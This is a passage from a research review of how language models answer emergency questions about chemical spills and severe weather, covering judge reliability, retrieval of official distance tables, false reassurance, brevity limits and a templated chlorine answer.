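Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others, because a gap leaves no text to attend to. When they replaced each missing line with a marker, scores rose by 35.7 per cent on average, which supports this explanation. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better, but in 2026 Fox and colleagues found a similar weakness with clinical notes.

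The instruction "Write down the downwind distance in this answer, or 'none'" is better than asking a judge whether anything is missing, because it gives the judge a specific item to look for. Ordinary software can then compare the distance with the table.

A model that grades answers against a checklist can still give an overall verdict that contradicts its own marks. In *IatroBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 marked each critical action as present, partly present or missing, and then chose a label for the whole answer. It labelled 329 answers as having addressed every critical action, but it had marked at least one action as missing in 98 of them. Software should therefore calculate the overall result from the individual marks.

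The choice of judge also affects the scores. Gringras gave all judges the same instructions and found that those from Google gave the lowest scores for harmful omissions, those from Anthropic the highest, and those from OpenAI scores in between. Two studies with different judges can therefore report different omission rates for equally complete answers. Heo and colleagues give a similar warning about their HealthBench results, because they used GPT-5 mini as the judge and OpenAI had used other models.

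One way to reduce this problem is to use several judges and trust only the results they agree on. Salvi and colleagues used four judges to score their first-aid assistant. Depending on the pair, two judges gave the same score out of 5 for only 53 to 64 per cent of the real answers, but their scores were within one point of each other for 92 to 98 per cent. The researchers counted one version of the assistant as better than another only if all four judges favoured it and the difference passed two statistical tests for each judge.

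The judges' perfect record on the control answers is encouraging, but every danger planted in them was an addition, the kind of fault judges find most easily. A test of emergency distances should also include a control with 0.9 miles changed to 0.2 and another with the distance deleted. If a judge gives full marks to either, its scores for the real answers are poor evidence of whether their numbers are present and correct.

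## What reduces these errors

Testing each remedy also helps show what caused the errors. If models leave out distances because they can't recall them, supplying the official table should fix most omissions. If they also confuse rows of the table, some wrong numbers will remain even when it is in the prompt. The evidence supports both explanations, though most of it concerns subjects other than chemical spills.

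### Supplying the official number

A developer can supply the number in two ways. In text retrieval, software divides official documents into passages, finds those most similar to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes its answer from those passages. In a direct lookup, the model only identifies the chemical, the size of the spill, the time of day and whether anything is burning. Ordinary software then finds the matching row in the table and copies the distance into the answer, so the model doesn't generate the number.

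Responders can look up distances directly in the guidebook's official phone app, without a language model. The app is available in English, French and Spanish, and PHMSA says existing copies update automatically to the 2024 edition. A firefighter who can read the UN number off the placard may get the distance sooner from the app than from a chatbot.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (Thomas, Shum and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of retrieval. It tested three small commercial models on 485 questions about a table with more than 3,000 entries, whose columns include a substance's hazard class and where on a ship it may travel. The models answered with and without web search, using little or no reasoning.

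| Model | Score without search, % | Score with search, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 | 69.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.9 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32.2 | 81.9 |

Search removed nearly three-quarters of GPT-5.4 Mini's errors, so missing knowledge probably explains most of them. It explains far fewer of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors. On average, search made no difference on multiple-choice questions about the rules. The maritime code is a paid publication, so a search may find only second-hand copies. The guidebook is easier to find online, but a search may return an old edition.

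A model can give a wrong answer even when the right document is in the prompt. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction* (Grill, Bayer and Berlinger, 2026) tested four models on filling in set fields from ten safety data sheets, in which manufacturers describe a chemical's hazards. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was right 84 per cent of the time. It missed 14 per cent of the values present and filled in 11 per cent of the fields that should have been blank. It averaged 82 per cent with extracted text and 73 per cent with the original PDF pages. Current models would probably do better than these older ones, but a clean table is still likely to be a safer input than a photograph of a guidebook page.

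### Where a lookup still fails

A lookup returns the wrong distance if it starts from the wrong chemical. Without search, the models that Thomas and colleagues tested averaged only 44.9 per cent when they had to give the official shipping name for a UN number. Software that finds the row by UN number doesn't need the name. A text search for chlorine can also return a passage about chlorine trifluoride or hydrogen chloride, and the model may not notice. *PHRBench* (2026), a test of 18 models, found that false statements in the prompt consistently lowered performance and that successful correction was relatively rare.

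Choosing the right row can be hard even when the chemical is known. If a firefighter reports "a leaking chlorine cylinder", three rows could apply. The isolation distance is 200 ft for one small cylinder. In the large-spill table that NOAA reproduces, it is 500 ft for one ton cylinder and 1,000 ft for several. The assistant has to ask about the cylinder or state which one it has assumed.

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested how 17 models passed information to other software. When a user left out a required value, the models tended to invent one rather than hold back the request. An assistant might therefore enter "day" for a firefighter who never mentioned the time, and the software would return the daytime distance of 0.2 miles even if it was night.

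In a similar example from *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), researchers removed the second half of a user's last message. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected that the question was cut off but guessed the rest and answered. The researchers acknowledge that a conditional answer can be reasonable in such cases, and giving the chlorine distances for both day and night is a conditional answer.

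The guidebook includes instructions for some cases where information is missing. If the user doesn't know the shipping name and the table lists several names under one UN number, the instruction is to use the entry with the largest protective action distances, according to the *ERG (Emergency Response Guidebook)*, in the online copy from LANUV, a German state environment agency. Software can apply that rule every time.

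Small error rates in the inputs also compound. Suppose a model identifies the chemical, the spill size, the time of day and the presence of fire with 97 per cent accuracy each, and the errors are independent. It will get all four right in only 89 per cent of cases, however accurate the table is. An answer should therefore show the inputs beside the distance, so that the crew can spot a wrong input.

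### E-KELL and later emergency assistants

Official data can supply a distance missing from a model's answer, but a condition can be lost between the source and the answer. Both happened with E-KELL, an early assistant for chemical leaks described in *Enhancing Emergency Decision-making with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used a language model and much manual correction to turn Chinese laws and safety standards into 2,264 short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "ammonia, cause, eye burns". For each question, the software retrieved the most relevant statements and instructed ChatGLM-6B, a small open model, to use only those.

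Fourteen firefighters and five emergency commanders rated answers to ten questions on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing which system had written each answer. The researchers also checked whether the answers met official standards.

| System | Accuracy | Conciseness | Answers that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-KELL | 9.09 | 9.03 | 10 of 10 |
| ChatGLM-6B alone | 8.54 | 8.80 | 4 of 10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.82 | 8.62 | 7 of 10 |

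The ratings differ much less than the compliance results. ChatGLM-6B on its own scored 8.54 for accuracy even though six of its ten answers broke the standards, so high ratings from professionals are weak evidence that an answer is safe to follow.

One question was how to isolate a warehouse leaking sulphur dioxide and propylene. E-KELL recommended isolating at least 500 metres and evacuating at least 1,500 metres downwind if the extent of the leak was unclear. The other two systems advised setting up an isolation zone and evacuating people nearby, but gave no distances.

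E-KELL also recommended 1,600 metres of isolation if the warehouse contained storage tanks or tank trucks. In the North American guidebook, that distance applies to many gases when such a tank is on fire. If the Chinese source has the same condition, E-KELL dropped it and applied the distance to any warehouse with a tank. A table row with a column for each condition is a better format for distances, because a statement with a subject, a relation and an object has no obvious place for "if on fire".

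The researchers also made an error in their fact-checking. They praised GPT-3.5 for warning that propylene reacts with water and makes a fire worse, but propylene doesn't react with water that way.

The models in this comparison are long out of date. A newer assistant, *SafeMate* (2025), retrieves passages from organisations such as the US Federal Emergency Management Agency and shows users the original sources. It groups and summarises passages to search long documents. This method suits general advice but could separate a distance from its column heading. There seems to be no published test of a 2025 or 2026 assistant that takes distances directly from the guidebook's tables.

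### Official alerts in the severe-weather study

The effect of official data is easier to isolate with weather warnings, because the same model can answer with and without the data. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) tested Stormwise, an assistant that fetches active alerts from the US National Weather Service and passes their headlines to Claude Sonnet 4.6. During a flash-flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, a version without the alerts had answered that there were none. Fadurudeen calls this false reassurance, a term that also covers answers that only imply there is no threat.

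Fadurudeen saved 117 real cases and replayed them through five versions of the assistant. Sixty-nine of the cases had an active alert, 32 were in the US with no alert, and 16 were outside the US. The "some alarm" column counts how many of the 32 US cases with no alert got a severity above "none".

| Version | Sees alerts | False reassurance | Some alarm on quiet days | Moderate or greater alarm on quiet days |
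|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormwise's own prompt | yes | 0 of 66 | 0% | 0% |
| Neutral prompt | yes | 0 of 69 | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| Neutral prompt | no | 26 of 69 (37.7%) | 96.9% | 46.9% |
| Neutral prompt, told to disclose that it can't see alerts | no | 31 of 69 (44.9%) | 100% | 46.9% |
| Bare question, no instructions | no | none, but no guidance | not measured | not measured |

In all 69 alert cases, the model given the bare question asked what the user was preparing for, so its result of zero doesn't mean it handled the alerts well.

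Supplying the alerts removed false reassurance under both prompts. Instructing the model to disclose that it couldn't see alerts did not reduce false reassurance. With that instruction, the model admitted the limitation in 12 answers, but 31 others still described calm conditions or no immediate threat, compared with 26 without the instruction. That difference could be due to chance. By analogy, giving a chatbot a table of distances should work better than telling it to admit when it doesn't know a distance.

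Even with the alerts, the model still raised false alarms on quiet days. Under the neutral prompt it did so in 28 of 32 cases, choosing the lowest level, "minor", in 27 of those. The tornado studies showed that it is uncertain how much such false alarms would weaken people's response to later warnings.

Stormwise's prompt included a sentence telling the model to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency. When Fadurudeen added only that sentence to the neutral prompt, the share of quiet days with some alarm fell from 87.5 to 31.3 per cent. Removing it from Stormwise's prompt raised the share only from 0 to 3.1 per cent, or one case. The sentence helps a sparse prompt a good deal, but something else in the full prompt also prevents false alarms.

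A spill assistant needs a similar instruction for chemicals that aren't in the distance table. A missing entry doesn't mean the chemical is harmless, so the assistant should give the minimum distance from the guide page. It should also distinguish a missing entry from a failed search.

Official data can mislead if the software doesn't check it. Ten apparent tsunami warnings in an earlier version of the dataset turned out to be test messages, and Stormwise would have passed them on as real. For the guidebook, the equivalent is checking which edition the software uses.

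An automatic search for telltale phrases missed 53 of the 57 false reassurances and wrongly indicated that the disclosure instruction had cut the rate from 21.7 to 5.8 per cent. Fadurudeen therefore relied on hand labels for all 342 answers to the alert cases, but was the only rater and had also built Stormwise. Fadurudeen rated the answers without seeing which version had produced them, but an answer that cited a warning was recognisable as coming from a version that had received the alerts.

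The definition of false reassurance also changed during the study. Fadurudeen first classified answers with a yes-or-no test and counted 6 of Stormwise's 66 as false reassurance. A later scheme with seven categories separated out answers that played down an alert or addressed the wrong hazard, and the count fell to zero. If those answers count as failures too, Stormwise failed in 7 of 66 cases and the neutral version without alerts in 52 of 69. The alerts therefore help a lot under either definition, but "0 per cent" doesn't mean that Stormwise's answers had no faults.

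The cases came from four days in October 2026, and the computer collecting them was asleep for 77 per cent of that time, so short-lived warnings are probably under-represented. There were no alerts in the most severe category, and the study didn't assess whether the safety advice was correct.

### Templates and length limits

Supplying a model with data doesn't necessarily shorten its answers. In the first-aid test by Salvi and colleagues, retrieval made the original model's answers longer and gave the fine-tuned model only a small gain.

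The most direct remedy for a buried number is a template that puts it first. *MIRA* (2026), a test of medical answers in two languages, tried a similar approach by telling five models to give immediate safety guidance first in urgent cases and explain afterwards. Answers became easier to act on for all five models, by 0.02 to 0.28 points, and more complete for all but DeepSeek, whose answers became slightly less complete. The researchers also added other rules about useful advice at the same time, so the order alone may not explain the improvement.

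When each fact has its own fixed field, a missing isolation distance leaves a visible blank, whereas a fluent paragraph can hide the omission. But fixed fields can also lead a model to invent values to fill them, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did with the safety data sheets, even though it was instructed to mark missing values as null. Software should check that every distance matches a row of the table and print "not found" if it doesn't.

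Asking a model to check its own answers is less promising. In one version of their assistant, Salvi and colleagues had the 2-billion-parameter model label its answers safe or unsafe, and replaced any it labeled unsafe with a fixed message about keeping the person still and watching their breathing. This hardly changed the average score.

Developers can also limit the number of tokens a model may produce, but this can cut off an answer instead of making it more concise. Stormwise had to fill in several fields within 500 tokens. Four of the 585 requests in the main test failed because required fields were missing, and three of those involved active alerts. When Fadurudeen replayed the failed cases, the answers needed 439 to 488 tokens, close to the limit, so the limit was probably the cause. A user in one of the more complicated emergencies would have received no answer.

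Telling a model to be brief works much better for some models than for others. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) measured the share of each answer's wording that matched a reference answer. When the prompt asked for a minimal answer, that share rose from 16 to 47 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, but only from 3 to 6 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) found that newer or more capable models did not consistently give shorter answers to questions that need only a short reply. Some models were nearly as brief as possible on factual questions but wrote far too much when the question was vague, as many emergency questions are.

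Training can shorten answers more consistently. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that a model trained on selected data gave shorter answers, and that at least 98 per cent of the reduction came from answering more briefly rather than refusing more often. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that training a model to prefer shorter responses cut their length by 30 to 60 per cent without a significant loss of accuracy. Most of that reduction came from incorrect responses, which were already much longer than correct ones. Both results are more encouraging than those from crude length penalties on reward models, which lowered factual accuracy, but neither study involved emergencies.

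### Whether forced brevity lowers accuracy

A word limit can improve a model's accuracy when its errors come from writing too much. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that small models did better than large ones on 115 of 1,485 problems. Limiting answers to 50 words on mathematics problems and 10 on reading questions raised the large models' accuracy on those 115 problems by 26 percentage points and lowered the small models' accuracy by 3 points.

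That gain is larger than a word limit would produce in general, because Hakim selected problems on which large models had done badly. The limit also did not narrow the gap on reading questions, where a model must combine information from several sentences. Finding a distance from a row, a column and a footnote is closer to that task than to arithmetic. Accuracy fell for both small and large models when they had to give only the final answer, which suggests that some working is useful.

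In *Phare*, Le Jeune and colleagues asked models questions based on false stories, with either a neutral instruction or one to answer briefly. The brief instruction made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting the false information, by as much as 20 per cent. Correcting a mistake takes more words than accepting it. If a firefighter asks which streets lie within 200 ft of a leaking chlorine rail car, the most useful reply is that the isolation distance is 3,000 ft, but a strict word limit makes a model more likely to just list the streets.

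Shortening guidance can also remove necessary instructions, as when the simplified telephone CPR script left out the phrase about hand position. But the fine-tuned first-aid model scored higher with much shorter answers, so which words are cut matters more than how many.

A model can avoid part of this conflict by reasoning before it writes the visible answer, but this takes time. On the dangerous-goods lookups, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 69.2 per cent with no reasoning, 81.2 with a little and 82.7 with a lot. If the questions ran one at a time, the average wait over the whole test was about 2, 8 and 32 seconds respectively. A little reasoning may justify the extra six seconds, but the next 24 seconds added only 1.5 percentage points. A direct table lookup should need less reasoning because the model doesn't have to recall the number.

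### A chlorine answer in a fixed format

For the firefighter with one small leaking chlorine cylinder and no fire, a template could produce this answer:

| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Isolate | 200 ft in every direction |
| Evacuate or shelter downwind | 0.2 miles by day, 0.9 miles at night |
| Only for | One small chlorine cylinder leaking, no fire |
| Source | 2024 guidebook, Table 1, UN 1017 |

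The answer has 34 words and takes about nine seconds to read. The crew reads the isolation distance within the first two seconds and can start moving people back before reading the rest. Software copies both distances from the table, and the third row shows how the model interpreted the question. If the cylinder turns out to be a ton container, the firefighter can see at once that the distances don't apply.

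The format needs another field for larger containers, because their downwind distances also depend on the wind. For a single ton cylinder, the downwind distance ranges from 0.3 miles on a windy day to 1.5 miles on a night with little wind. If the wind speed is unknown, the template could show the longest distances for day and night (0.9 and 1.5 miles) and label them "light wind".

The short answer doesn't help the incident commander choose between evacuation and shelter, or mention that gas will travel beyond the downwind distance in about one leak in ten. It also omits the half-mile isolation distance for a burning tank, except for the hint in the words "no fire", and doesn't explain why the guide page has 330 ft instead of 200.

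It also omits first aid and the advice, which NOAA reproduces, to stay upwind, keep out of low areas and wear breathing apparatus. The assistant can show a crew the omitted guidance on a second screen, but a public version should begin with "Move away from the gas", even though that puts five words before the first number.
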